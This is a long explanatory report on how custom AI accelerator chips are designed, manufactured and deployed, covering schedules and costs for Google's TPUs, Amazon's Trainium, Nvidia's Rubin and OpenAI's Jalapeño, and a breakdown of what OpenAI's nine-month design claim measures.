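# Custom AI chips: how fast they can be designed, and how chip supply limits frontier AI labs

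## How an AI chip gets from idea to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, most of which is multiplying large tables of numbers. The most familiar accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which Nvidia sells. Google has designed its own accelerators for more than a decade. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own, and frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have begun to do the same. OpenAI showed its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists the usual motives: more compute (the computing power available to a lab), lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia.

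Jalapeño drew attention mostly for its timetable. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and the chip company Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out, the handover of a finished layout to the factory, in nine months. At that point no working chip exists, and filling a data centre with them takes considerably longer. Much of the remaining work happens in other companies' factories.

### Custom chips and GPUs

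Nvidia sells the same GPU to many customers, so the GPU has to handle whatever they run on it. A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), only has to handle the workloads of the company that designed it, and that company doesn't sell it as a general product. Sassine Ghazi, who runs the design-software company Synopsys, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Synopsys CEO Sassine Ghazi About Designing Chips* that a cloud company may find that 70% of a general-purpose chip does nothing for its application, and would rather have a chip made of the other 30%. He says an ordinary chip vendor won't build that chip because it doesn't know the workload and couldn't make money on a product with a single buyer.

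Specialising is risky, though. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that GPUs remain the flexible default and the main hardware for training, while custom chips do better at scale on stable, high-volume workloads. A design costs hundreds of millions of dollars before the first chip exists, so it only makes sense if that cost is spread across a very large number of chips and the workload still exists when they arrive. Google's Amin Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so each generation of the company's tensor processing units (TPUs) rests on a guess about what people will want by the time it ships.

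### Why training and inference want different hardware

Training creates a model by running enormous amounts of text through the hardware and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference runs the finished model for users in two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the user's whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it.

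Training and prefill keep the arithmetic units busy, because the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to many tokens. Decode doesn't allow that. For every new token the chip has to read the weights again, use each of them once and move on. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, accordingly describe decode as memory-bound: the rate at which memory delivers data sets the pace, and extra arithmetic capacity goes to waste. Engineers express this with the roofline model,

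attainable operations per second = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the workload performs per byte it reads. In decode I is tiny, so B × I is the smaller term and P hardly matters.

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, for example, takes up 140 gigabytes. Ma and Patterson list Nvidia's Rubin GPU with eight memory stacks at 2,048 gigabytes per second each, or about 16,400 in total. Reading all the weights once therefore takes about 8.5 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation on one such chip to roughly 117 tokens per second, however much arithmetic the chip can do. Serving many users together helps because they share each read of the weights. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a running record of the tokens so far, which the chip rereads at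 every step. Patel and Singh calculate that this cache reaches about 43 gigabytes for a single 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

In January 2026 Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. Three months later Google announced two separate chips, the TPU 8t with more arithmetic capacity for training and the TPU 8i with more memory bandwidth for inference, though Vahdat says either chip can do both. Jalapeño is also an inference chip.

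### From plan to frozen logic

The fullest public walk through the process comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, break a chip project into thirteen steps and call it a multi-year relay race. (EDA, electronic design automation, is the software that engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market.)

The first step is planning, which the lab or cloud company does for a custom chip. Its team decides what the chip is for and sets targets for performance, power, silicon area, cost and date. It also picks a manufacturing process and a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that makes chips for other firms. Most accelerators introduced in 2026 use N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes. Wong and colleagues add that planners increasingly need to talk to suppliers about wafers, memory and packaging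 before there is a design, because all three are scarce.

Then the architects divide the chip into blocks. They give each block an area budget, decide how much memory to put on the chip and how wide to make the connections, and simulate many variants to see which performs best. A lab's knowledge of its own models is most useful at this stage. Google, for instance, sized the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i to fit the key-value caches of its reasoning models.

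Once the architecture is settled, engineers write the RTL (register-transfer level) code, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. RTL specifies the chip's logic, meaning which data moves between which registers on each clock cycle and what happens to it on the way. It doesn't specify where anything sits on the silicon. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in a typical large chip is custom work. The rest comes from earlier designs or from licensed "IP blocks", which are modules already designed and tested by another company. Arm licenses processor cores, Synopsys licenses memory controllers and standard interfaces, and Broadcom contributes its own high-speed connections when it handles the rest of a customer's chip. This reuse is one of the main ways to save time. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* cites Broadcom's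 reuse of logic across customers as a reason it can deliver quickly.

Verification is the largest job in the project. Its purpose is to find the errors in the RTL while they are still cheap to fix, and the difficulty is the number of situations a big chip can get into. (AMD's MI455X, an extreme case, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies.) Engineers attack the problem in several ways:

- Simulation runs the RTL in software. The engineer defines what counts as a legal input, the tool generates millions of random inputs within those limits, and a scoreboard compares the results with a reference model.
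- Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every possible input, or produces a counterexample. It works well on control logic and runs out of capacity on wide arithmetic blocks.
- Emulation loads the design onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips, which run it about a thousand times faster than software simulation does.

Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of total project effort, depending on the design. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, puts it at roughly half of project time. The two figures are compatible because effort and time are different quantities and 70% is a maximum. Half is probably the better estimate for an ordinary project. About 90% of the test cases go quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of writing tests for obscure situations.

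The team declares RTL freeze when the tests cover everything it planned to test and no serious bugs remain open. After that, the logic may change only through a formal change order, and the team must check the design again each time.

### From frozen logic to tape-out

Physical design turns the RTL code into a chip layout. Synthesis software first translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, choosing each gate from a library of ready-made cells that the foundry or another supplier provides for the foundry's process. Engineers then draw up a floorplan, place millions of cells within it, build the network that carries the clock signal, and route the wires. The tools repeat these steps many times because the choices affect each other: cells packed too tightly leave no room for wires, and a longer wire can make a signal late. Before AI-driven tools arrived, according to Ghazi, an engineer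 would try five or six settings on a block of perhaps a million gates, wait a week for the results, adjust and wait another week. He told Stratechery that physical design takes longer than any other phase, but Wong and colleagues say that most engineering hours go into writing and verifying RTL. Both may be right if Ghazi means elapsed time rather than engineering hours.

Around this stage, a design partner often takes over and turns the customer's design into something a foundry can manufacture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, names Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner for TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip as partners that support Amazon's in-house chip team, Annapurna Labs. OpenAI did the core design of its chip, Broadcom implemented it, and the manufacturer Celestica contributed boards and racks. The foundry and the design-software firm also stay involved. Ghazi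 said he could not think of a customer designing at 3 nanometres or below without close three-way work between the customer, Synopsys and TSMC.

Sign-off is the last set of checks before manufacturing. Software checks the layout against the foundry's design rules, which fill more than a thousand pages for an advanced process, and confirms that the wiring matches the intended circuit. It also checks that every signal arrives on time across the expected range of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, and that every transistor gets enough power. A failure can send the team back to the layout or even to the RTL. Once everything passes, the team exports the layout as a file and sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

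### Masks, wafers and packages

The foundry uses the file to make a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. An advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. Machines then project these patterns onto wafers, 12-inch discs of silicon, building up transistors and wiring layer by layer. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. N3 takes well over a thousand process steps, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. TSMC planned to start mass production on N3 in the second half of 2022, but its chief executive told investors to expect the first revenue in early 2023 because the wafers would take that long to finish.

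Published fabrication times vary, partly because they describe different things. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in their overview, and later give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. The trade site EMSNow gives an average of 12 weeks for all chips and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. For an accelerator on N3 in normal production, three to four months seems about right. A customer can get the first few wafers of a new design several weeks sooner by paying for a "hot lot", which is processed ahead of other orders.

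The processor dies from the wafer factory still have to be combined with memory to make an accelerator. Other companies, including SK Hynix and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that decode depends on. HBM consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, up to 16 high in the current HBM4 generation. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a connecting layer whose wiring is far denser than a circuit board's. Packaging also allows bigger processors to be built from several dies, since lithography machines can't print a die larger than 26 by 33 millimetres.

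Packaging can't start until the HBM arrives, so a missing memory stack holds up a processor die that is otherwise ready. In the model behind its *AI Chip Components* dataset, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's production takes one to four weeks to test and cut up the wafer, then about eight weeks for CoWoS, final assembly and testing. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives four to eight weeks for assembling and testing chips in general, so eight is plausible for one of the most complicated packages in the industry.

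Fabrication and packaging together take roughly five to seven months. Reuters similarly reported, in *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year* (carried by The Edge Malaysia), that a typical tape-out takes roughly six months to produce a finished chip unless the customer pays substantially more to speed it up.

### Bring-up, steppings and the ramp

Bring-up is the testing and programming of the first chips to come back. Engineers mount them on special boards, measure the signals, load the firmware developed on emulators, and look for faults. Sometimes the chip doesn't start. More often it starts but malfunctions in particular situations, and the team has to work out whether it can work around the fault in firmware or must change the silicon. A batch of chips also goes through burn-in, typically 72 to 168 hours of running hot, to expose parts that would fail early.

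The first version of the silicon is labelled A0. If it needs a correction, the foundry makes a new version, called a stepping, with new masks. Going from A0 to A1 usually means small changes to the wiring layers. Engineers can test such a fix before paying for new masks by using a focused ion beam to cut and add wires on an existing chip. Going from A0 to B0 means changing the design itself, which then has to go through verification and physical design again and usually requires a full mask set. Some chips need many steppings. Intel's Sapphire Rapids processor reached E5.

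Wong and colleagues say that A0 rarely goes into production, and survey data support this. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents working on chips of this general kind had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure calls for some caution because the 320 respondents in that group work on all sorts of chips, Siemens sells verification software, and a project can miss "first-silicon success" because of a fault that is cheap to correct. But newcomers shouldn't expect to beat the average. In a Siemens article on the 2024 survey, *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the decline in first-silicon success was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including cloud giants.

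Extensive checking still misses problems because of interactions, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*. Even if every block is correct and the software starts normally in emulation, the product may still fail when firmware, power management and real workloads first run together on the actual chip. This applies to AI accelerators, which have plenty of all three.

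A stepping that passes then goes into servers. Engineers test it with its boards, drivers and network, and the first racks start doing real work. Next comes the volume ramp, the months in which output grows from samples to mass production. The ramp depends partly on yield, the share of dies that work. Designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged part, and Nvidia's GPUs almost never ship with every processing unit enabled. According to EMSNow, raising yields and volumes takes around 24 weeks. The customer's wafer allocation, the share of output the foundry has promised it, also limits the ramp.

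### What a chip project costs

Reuters' industry sources said in February 2025 that a single version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million to design, and that the software and peripherals around it could double the bill. In April 2026, Reuters' sources again put the figure at roughly half a billion dollars, in a story that The Star ran as *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026). The consultancy IBS estimates $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, the next manufacturing generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, together nearly two-thirds of the total.

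Not everyone believes numbers like these. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* notes that IBS priced a 5-nanometre design at $542 million in 2018, and argues that only two or three such chips would exist if that were true. The cost depends heavily on how much logic and software a company can reuse. Still, the order of magnitude seems right, since Wong and colleagues also put the cost of a new design in the hundreds of millions. An extra mask set is a significant expense but affordable on that budget. The delay it brings is often the bigger loss, and Wong and colleagues estimate that losing three months in the current market costs billions.

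### Which steps can overlap

Before tape-out, a good team runs many of the steps in parallel. Verification starts as soon as there is some RTL to test. Layout engineers can try out early versions of a block while its designers are still correcting it, and newer design tools run timing and layout checks earlier, so problems surface sooner. Software development overlaps the most. Emulators let programmers boot an operating system and test drivers months before any silicon arrives. Working in parallel saves calendar time but risks rework, since a late change to the logic can undo finished layout.

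After tape-out, far fewer steps can be rearranged. The foundry needs a final layout to make masks and masks to process wafers, packaging needs both finished dies and HBM, and bring-up needs packaged chips. A new stepping depends on the results of bring-up and then has to go back through the factory. A company can pay to speed up some of this, mainly through hot lots for small batches. It can also order production wafers before bring-up is over, but any fault found later will then be in all of them.

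So better design tools or more engineers mostly shorten the time before tape-out. They can also save time afterwards if better verification avoids a stepping, but they don't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory.

### Four intervals

Companies announce chip schedules with different starting and finishing lines, and comparing them requires fixed ones. Four intervals cover the whole route.

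| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | General figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to tape-out | Design work begins | The finished layout goes to the foundry | 1.5–2 years for an ASIC from scratch (Tom's Hardware) |
| Tape-out to first chips | The finished layout goes to the foundry | Packaged samples reach the engineers | About six months, less with expedited manufacturing (The Edge Malaysia) |
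| First chips to first deployment | Packaged samples reach the engineers | Chips do real work in a data centre | Varies with the number of steppings, each of which adds months |
| First deployment to volume | Chips do real work in a data centre | Output reaches mass production | Around 24 weeks to raise yields and volumes (EMSNow) |

The first of these has the vaguest start. A project might begin with the first hire, management's approval, the first architectural sketch or the first line of RTL, which can be many months apart. For Jalapeño, OpenAI counts nine months from "initial design", while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring.

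Tape-out is a well-defined event, but a chip with several steppings has several tape-outs, and an announcement may refer to any of them. First deployment is less precise, since a single rack answering users' queries qualifies. Volume has no natural threshold, so a claim to have reached it means little without a date and a number of chips or gigawatts.

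## How long earlier AI chip programmes took

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have all designed AI accelerators, and most have designed more than one. They announce launches and occasionally mention a tape-out, but rarely say when the work began. The available dates are enough to estimate a normal pace of roughly two to three years from the start of design to the first chips running in a data centre. Google's first TPU is the best-known exception.

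### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition models. It started a high-priority project to make an inference chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. That period runs until the chips were working in data centres, so it covers three of the four intervals, whereas OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño end at tape-out.

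Norman Jouppi, the project's technical lead, says that it started in late 2013 and that the chip was in fabrication by late 2014 (*Architectures for the AI Era*, 2025). The design therefore took about a year at most, and the rest of the manufacturing, testing and installation took a few months.

Google's chip was simple, at least by today's standards. It was made on a 28-nanometre process, the same generation as Nvidia's K80 GPU and a step behind the 22-nanometre process of Intel's server processors of the time. Its die was no more than half the size of Intel's. It used ordinary DDR3 memory, so Google did not have to wait for HBM or advanced packaging. Google rated the chip at 75 watts, whereas *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives 900 to 1,150 watts for a single processor die of Nvidia's Rubin.

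The chip also had less logic to get wrong. A grid of 65,536 identical multiply-and-add units did most of the computation, and the grid and its data buffers filled about two-thirds of the die. Control logic, which is much larger and harder to design in a GPU, took up 2%. The chip had about a dozen instructions, and the host server sent them instead of the chip fetching them. Google mounted the chip on a card that fitted a disk slot in its existing servers, so it didn't need new ones.

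To save time, Jouppi and colleagues left out support for sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) and many energy-saving features. On one of the neural networks that Google tested, a TPU at 10% load drew 88% of the power it drew at full load. The team also modelled the chip they might have designed on the same process with more time. Faster memory would have given it more than five times the bandwidth. Including the time spent exchanging data with the host server, that chip would have run Google's six main applications 1.9 times as fast on average, or 3.2 times as fast when weighting each application by its use. A 50% higher clock speed would have made almost no difference, since most of the applications were memory-bound. A few more months of design might therefore have doubled or tripled the value of each chip, but Google would have had no TPUs in the meantime.

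Google was also lucky. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) quotes Jouppi as saying that the team shipped the first silicon "with no bug fixes or mask changes". Only 5% of respondents in Siemens' 2026 survey reported something similar. One revision of the silicon would have added months to the 15-month schedule. The team was also still hiring logic designers and verification engineers while it built the chip, which makes the schedule more impressive and probably harder to repeat. Sato and Young say that a custom chip usually takes several years.

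### Later TPUs

The second TPU is a better guide to how long a chip takes under normal conditions. Jouppi says that in late 2014, while the factory was making the first TPU, Google decided to build the second. By May 2017, about two and a half years later, it was running in data centres. It was a much harder project than the first because TPU v2 had to train models as well as run them, it used HBM, and Google connected 256 of the chips into one supercomputer.

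The schedule was again aggressive, so the basic plan, according to Jouppi's slides, was "Don't invent anything more than necessary". The engineers started from a familiar kind of processor that already had a compiler and added matrix operations to it. They cooled the machine with air partly because that got it into service sooner. The project still took twice as long as the first TPU.

Google's current estimate is similar. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) says it takes two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator. This is the most useful single figure in the public record, because it comes from people who have done it repeatedly and has a clear endpoint, deployment. But it is a general remark in a paper about architecture, and the paper doesn't break it down by generation.

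The launch dates look less regular. Google's training TPUs came out in 2017 (v2), 2018 (v3), 2021 (v4), 2023 (v5p) and 2025 (Ironwood), with gaps of one, three, two and two years. Because projects overlap, these gaps don't measure development time. TPU v3 arrived a year after v2 because it was largely the same chip. Most of the team was busy with the bring-up of v2, which Jouppi says allowed only limited changes to the logic. The engineers stayed on the same 16-nanometre process, doubled the number of matrix units and raised the clock from 700 to 940 megahertz. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team* quotes them calling v3 a "mid-life kicker" that built on what they already had.

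Google has continued to reuse earlier work. A block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, according to Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 paper, and Google has kept the same compiler framework throughout. New generations mostly have more and bigger units and faster connections. This probably helps explain why Google still takes only two to three years per generation, even though Ironwood has two processor dies and twelve times the HBM capacity of TPU v2.

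Only the end of the eighth generation's schedule is public. In April 2026 Vahdat wrote that Google had foreseen the demand for inference chips "several years ago", and promised that the TPU 8t and 8i would be generally available later that year. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed both chips as "Coming soon" after Google had added two more systems to the generation.

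### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon's first AI chip took about three years. *Amazon Plans to Rival Nvidia With Its Own AI Chips* (Day, King and Bass, 2024) reports that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, assigned four engineers to explore the idea in late 2016. The resulting inference chip, Inferentia, reached Amazon's data centres by December 2019. The training chips, called Trainium, came next.

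Amazon now aims to release a new chip about every 18 months and is roughly on target so far. Trainium2 was shipping to data centres in November 2024. Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025) reports that Trainium3 became available to customers on 2 December 2025, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* says that Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. If Amazon meets that schedule, the two generations after Trainium2 will have taken 32 to 37 months, or 16 to 19 months each.

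Amazon's Trainium chips also take longer to develop than the time between launches. Powered by AI's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, says that engineers first switch on a new chip after 18 months of work. Fabrication and packaging take around six months of that, so the team probably reaches tape-out after about a year. Once the first chips arrive, the team still has to test them and build and install the servers.

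Amazon saves some of that time by starting on the system early. Before TSMC had produced a working Trainium2, the engineers mounted two older chips on the new board to develop the control software and look for electrical interference. They also replaced most of the server's internal cables with printed circuit boards. Rami Sinno, who runs chip design and testing, told Day and colleagues that this simplification let the team move faster.

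Amazon's launches also show that a chip can be announced well before it is available in volume. Amazon unveiled Trainium2 at its 2023 re:Invent conference, about a year before the chips were shipping to data centres (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Trainium3 was already in "a few data centers" when Amazon launched it. But according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), Trainium3 wafers enter production from early 2026, with a large increase in output in the second half of the year, so Amazon opened the chip to customers before most of the wafers had entered production.

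Microsoft announced its Maia accelerator in late 2023. A year later, according to Day and colleagues, it had been testing the chip internally and had only just begun using it, alongside Nvidia's chips, for the service that lets customers build applications on OpenAI's models. They also report that people in the industry considered Microsoft a couple of generations behind Amazon.

In August 2026 Shan and colleagues wrote that neither Microsoft's nor Meta's programme had got off the ground, although both had been running for much longer than OpenAI's. That is too harsh if "off the ground" means running real work, since Microsoft's Maia was doing so in 2024. It seems more accurate about volume, at least for Meta. Chiam and colleagues expect Meta's accelerator, MTIA, to move to N3 along with everyone else's, but in much smaller numbers.

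### Nvidia's yearly releases

Nvidia tries to launch a new AI chip every year, but not every launch is a new architecture, so the gap with Google and Amazon is smaller than it sounds. Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell to customers in November 2024, and Shan and colleagues put the first shipments of its successor, Rubin, in August 2026, about 21 months later. Blackwell Ultra, which came in between, is a version of Blackwell with 50% more memory.

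Rubin's tape-out is one of the few with a reported date. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia completed the tape-out of the packaged design in October 2025, about ten months before the first customer systems shipped. Nvidia may have sent the layouts of the individual processor dies to the factory earlier, in which case the interval was longer. Nvidia is very experienced and has a lot of influence over its suppliers, so ten months is probably close to the shortest anyone can manage with a chip this complicated.

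A new chip doesn't immediately replace the old one. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to ship in larger numbers than the newer Rubin throughout the year, because Blackwell's platform and supply chain were more mature.

Day and colleagues link the "production issues" with Nvidia's Blackwell chip to the company's yearly cadence. In 2024 Nvidia had to change one of the chip's masks to improve yield. A fault like this takes longer to fix than an error that engineers catch in the RTL code, because the factory has to make new wafers.

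### The record by interval

The table sorts these schedules into the four intervals. Most published figures span more than one interval, so they have their own column. A cell is empty where there is no reliable pair of dates.

| Programme | Start to tape-out | Tape-out to first chips | First chips to first deployment | First deployment to volume | Figures that span intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
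| TPU v1 | About a year at most (Jouppi) | | | | 15 months from start to deployment |
| TPU v2 | | | | | About 2.5 years from decision to deployment |
| Google's general estimate | | | | | 2–3 years from design to deployment |
| Inferentia | | | | | About 3 years from first exploration to deployment |
| Trainium, recent generations | | | | | 18 months from start to first chips (Powered by AI) |
| Trainium3 | | | | 7–12 months, as forecast in March 2026 (Chiam and colleagues) | |
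| Maia | | | | | About a year from announcement to use in a customer service |
| Rubin | | | | | About 10 months from packaged-design tape-out to first shipments (Shan and colleagues) |

The two middle columns are empty because none of these accounts gives the dates on both sides of bring-up. A faulty first stepping would show up in those intervals, so without them an outsider usually can't tell whether a 30-month project spent 24 months on design, or 15 on design and the rest on repairs.

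### Is 18 to 24 months fast?

Articles about Jalapeño often compare its nine months with a norm of 18 to 24 months to tape-out. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out "is considered fast" for a frontier accelerator. The article gives no data for the claim and doesn't say who considers it fast, and a note below the text says that generative AI helped produce it. Tom's Hardware gives 1.5 to 2 years as the ordinary time for a custom chip designed from scratch. The two claims conflict unless they refer to different kinds of chip.

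The programmes in the table allow a rough check on design time. If Google needs two to three years in all, and everything after tape-out takes about ten months, as it did for Nvidia's Rubin, then design takes 14 to 26 months. The same subtraction gives about 26 months for Inferentia, about 12 for Amazon's recent chips, and at most about 12 for the first TPU. These estimates are crude because Google and Amazon may well take longer than Nvidia between tape-out and deployment, which would mean their design times were shorter.

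So 18 to 24 months looks normal for a new design and rather slow for an experienced team extending an existing one. A nine-month design would still be quicker than anything in the table, but how much quicker depends on when you start counting. Shan and colleagues count 16 months for Jalapeño from the first hiring, which is within the range for Google.

### Where programmes lose time

Blackwell lost time in the factory. Several of the other programmes had trouble elsewhere, or narrowly avoided it.

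Late changes to the specification are a danger in a field that moves this quickly. In early 2015, when Google was already designing TPU v2, researchers published a technique called batch normalisation, which made training much faster. Google had to support it, and because the chip's logic was not yet final, its engineers could enlarge the vector unit and add a new operation. If the technique had appeared after RTL freeze, they would have had to choose between delaying the chip and shipping one that was badly suited to new models.

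A shortage of engineers often limits chip programmes. The Next Platform, drawing on a retrospective by the TPU team, reports that Google limited both the budget and the number of engineers, so the team decided which goals needed excellent results and which needed only adequate ones. The shortage also limited the changes in TPU v3, because engineers who are still fixing the last chip can't design the next one. If a company has only one chip team, a difficult bring-up therefore delays both the current chip and the next one. A company that loses experienced engineers halfway through a project presumably does worse.

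Installation can also delay the use of finished chips. Google couldn't use a TPU v3 supercomputer until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late component delayed the whole machine. From TPU v4 onwards, optical switches made each rack independent, and Jouppi and colleagues write that Google could use each group of 64 chips as soon as it was ready. The switches sped up deployment but did not shorten the time needed to design the chips.

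Software often takes the longest, and the four intervals exclude it because the work continues after deployment. The original TPU needed all 24 mebibytes of its main on-chip memory for its first 18 months in service, because Google was still developing a better way to allocate it. The improved software needed only 14 mebibytes for the largest application. Google could rewrite its own programs, but Amazon has to persuade outside customers to move theirs. In 2024, Day and colleagues described Amazon's programming tools as in their infancy compared with Nvidia's. An industry veteran told them that checking a transferred project for errors could take engineers hundreds of hours. Databricks, a data company that had agreed to use Trainium, expected to spend weeks or months getting its work to run.

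### Why published schedules look better than the real ones

Companies choose their own starting dates. Amazon's three years for Inferentia start with four engineers exploring an idea. Counting from the first RTL code would shorten that figure, perhaps by a year. The "18 months of work" behind a new Trainium has no stated start date. Google's 15 months are more trustworthy because a second account gives compatible dates, but both accounts come from the people who built the chip.

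Successful projects are also much more likely to have a published schedule. Google described its first TPU in detail in 2017, after the chip had been in use for two years and had outperformed the alternatives. A company that cancels a chip after a bad tape-out has little reason to publish its schedule, and its partners are usually bound by confidentiality. The table therefore contains chips that reached customers or data centres, and the average for all projects started must be worse, though we don't know by how much.

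It is also hard to say when a chip's development began when it inherits so much from the previous chip. Ironwood, for example, uses an architecture that Google began designing in 2014. A new entrant can make up for some of this head start by hiring experienced people, licensing ready-made blocks and paying a design partner, but its total development time then leaves out the years of work other companies had already done.

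The time to a first deployment may understate how long a lab needs to get large numbers of useful chips. Naveen Rao, a chip veteran at Databricks, told Day and colleagues that he had never seen an exception to the "three-generation rule", under which a product's third generation either sells well enough to justify the investment or fails. Trainium2 was Amazon's third generation. Demand for the earlier chips was slow at first, and Amazon was only beginning to ship Trainium2 in late 2024, eight years after it assigned four engineers to look into the idea.

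## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the nine-month claim

OpenAI has released more dates for Jalapeño than most companies do for their chips, and outside reporting adds several others. The first hires were in mid-2024, and mass production is planned for late 2027. The nine-month claim covers only the period from about February to November 2025.

### The calendar so far

Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's labs for SemiAnalysis, write that the company began hiring its chip team in mid-2024. OpenAI's engineers presented the next few dates in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference on new processors. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) summarises their timeline as an architecture concept in late 2024, RTL freeze during 2025 and tape-out late that year. Shan and colleagues put the tape-out in November 2025.

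The nine-month period ending in November 2025 began in February. That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI would finalise its first chip design within the year, so the project was already far enough along for outsiders to hear about it.

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026. By then OpenAI had samples in its labs running AI models, including the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at the target production clock speed and power. In late August, according to Shan and colleagues, the factory was already making a second version, the B0 stepping.

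OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but as of early December there seems to be no public report that it has. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that the company had shipped Jalapeño in the previous quarter. But in the transcript of that call, Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Tan uses the phrase "production shipments" for Google's TPU 8i but not for Jalapeño. A week before the call, OpenAI had said it was still qualifying the chip for production, so Broadcom had probably shipped units for testing.

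The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported in early December that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), relaying the story, adds that SB Energy was still trying to borrow money to build the data centre and that Jalapeño won't ship on a large scale until late 2027.

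OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reports that Tan called the late-2026 stage "small prototype development", with production ramping up in 2027 and reaching "full tilt" in the first half of 2028. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI will be gathering reliability data with its data-centre partners through January, and that its next goal is 100 megawatts. Broadcom plans for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, which is compatible with the other forecasts if most of it arrives in the last few months of the year, when Shan and colleagues expect most of the output.

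The June announcement sounded more ambitious. In it, Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres "beginning in 2026", which readers could easily take to mean a gigawatt of chips that year. The original plan was to bring the first racks online in the second half of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported when the two companies announced their collaboration. If a few racks start running in December, OpenAI will have narrowly met that plan.

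### What the nine months measure

In the summary of its June announcement, OpenAI says it took Jalapeño "from design to production in nine months", but further down it describes the nine months as running "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out". Broadcom's version of the announcement (Broadcom, 2026) has the same mismatch. The summary is wrong on any normal meaning of "production", because seven months after tape-out OpenAI had samples in a lab, and the production ramp comes in 2027.

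The longer wording is accurate if "initial design" means initial RTL, as OpenAI's engineers seem to have meant at Hot Chips. ServeTheHome reports that they counted the nine months from that point. No other reading fits the dates, since counting from the architecture concept in late 2024 gives about a year.

Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring, when they say design work began. Both counts are defensible, but counting from RTL leaves out the architecture phase, which included much of OpenAI's own contribution, while the 16-month count includes early months when the project had hardly any designers.

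Shan and colleagues mention a third nine-month period, unrelated to the claim. They write that OpenAI got its August test results "just 9 months into the program". The programme was about two years old by then, so they must mean nine months after tape-out.

The table shows how much the choice matters. The hiring and concept dates could each be off by a month or two.

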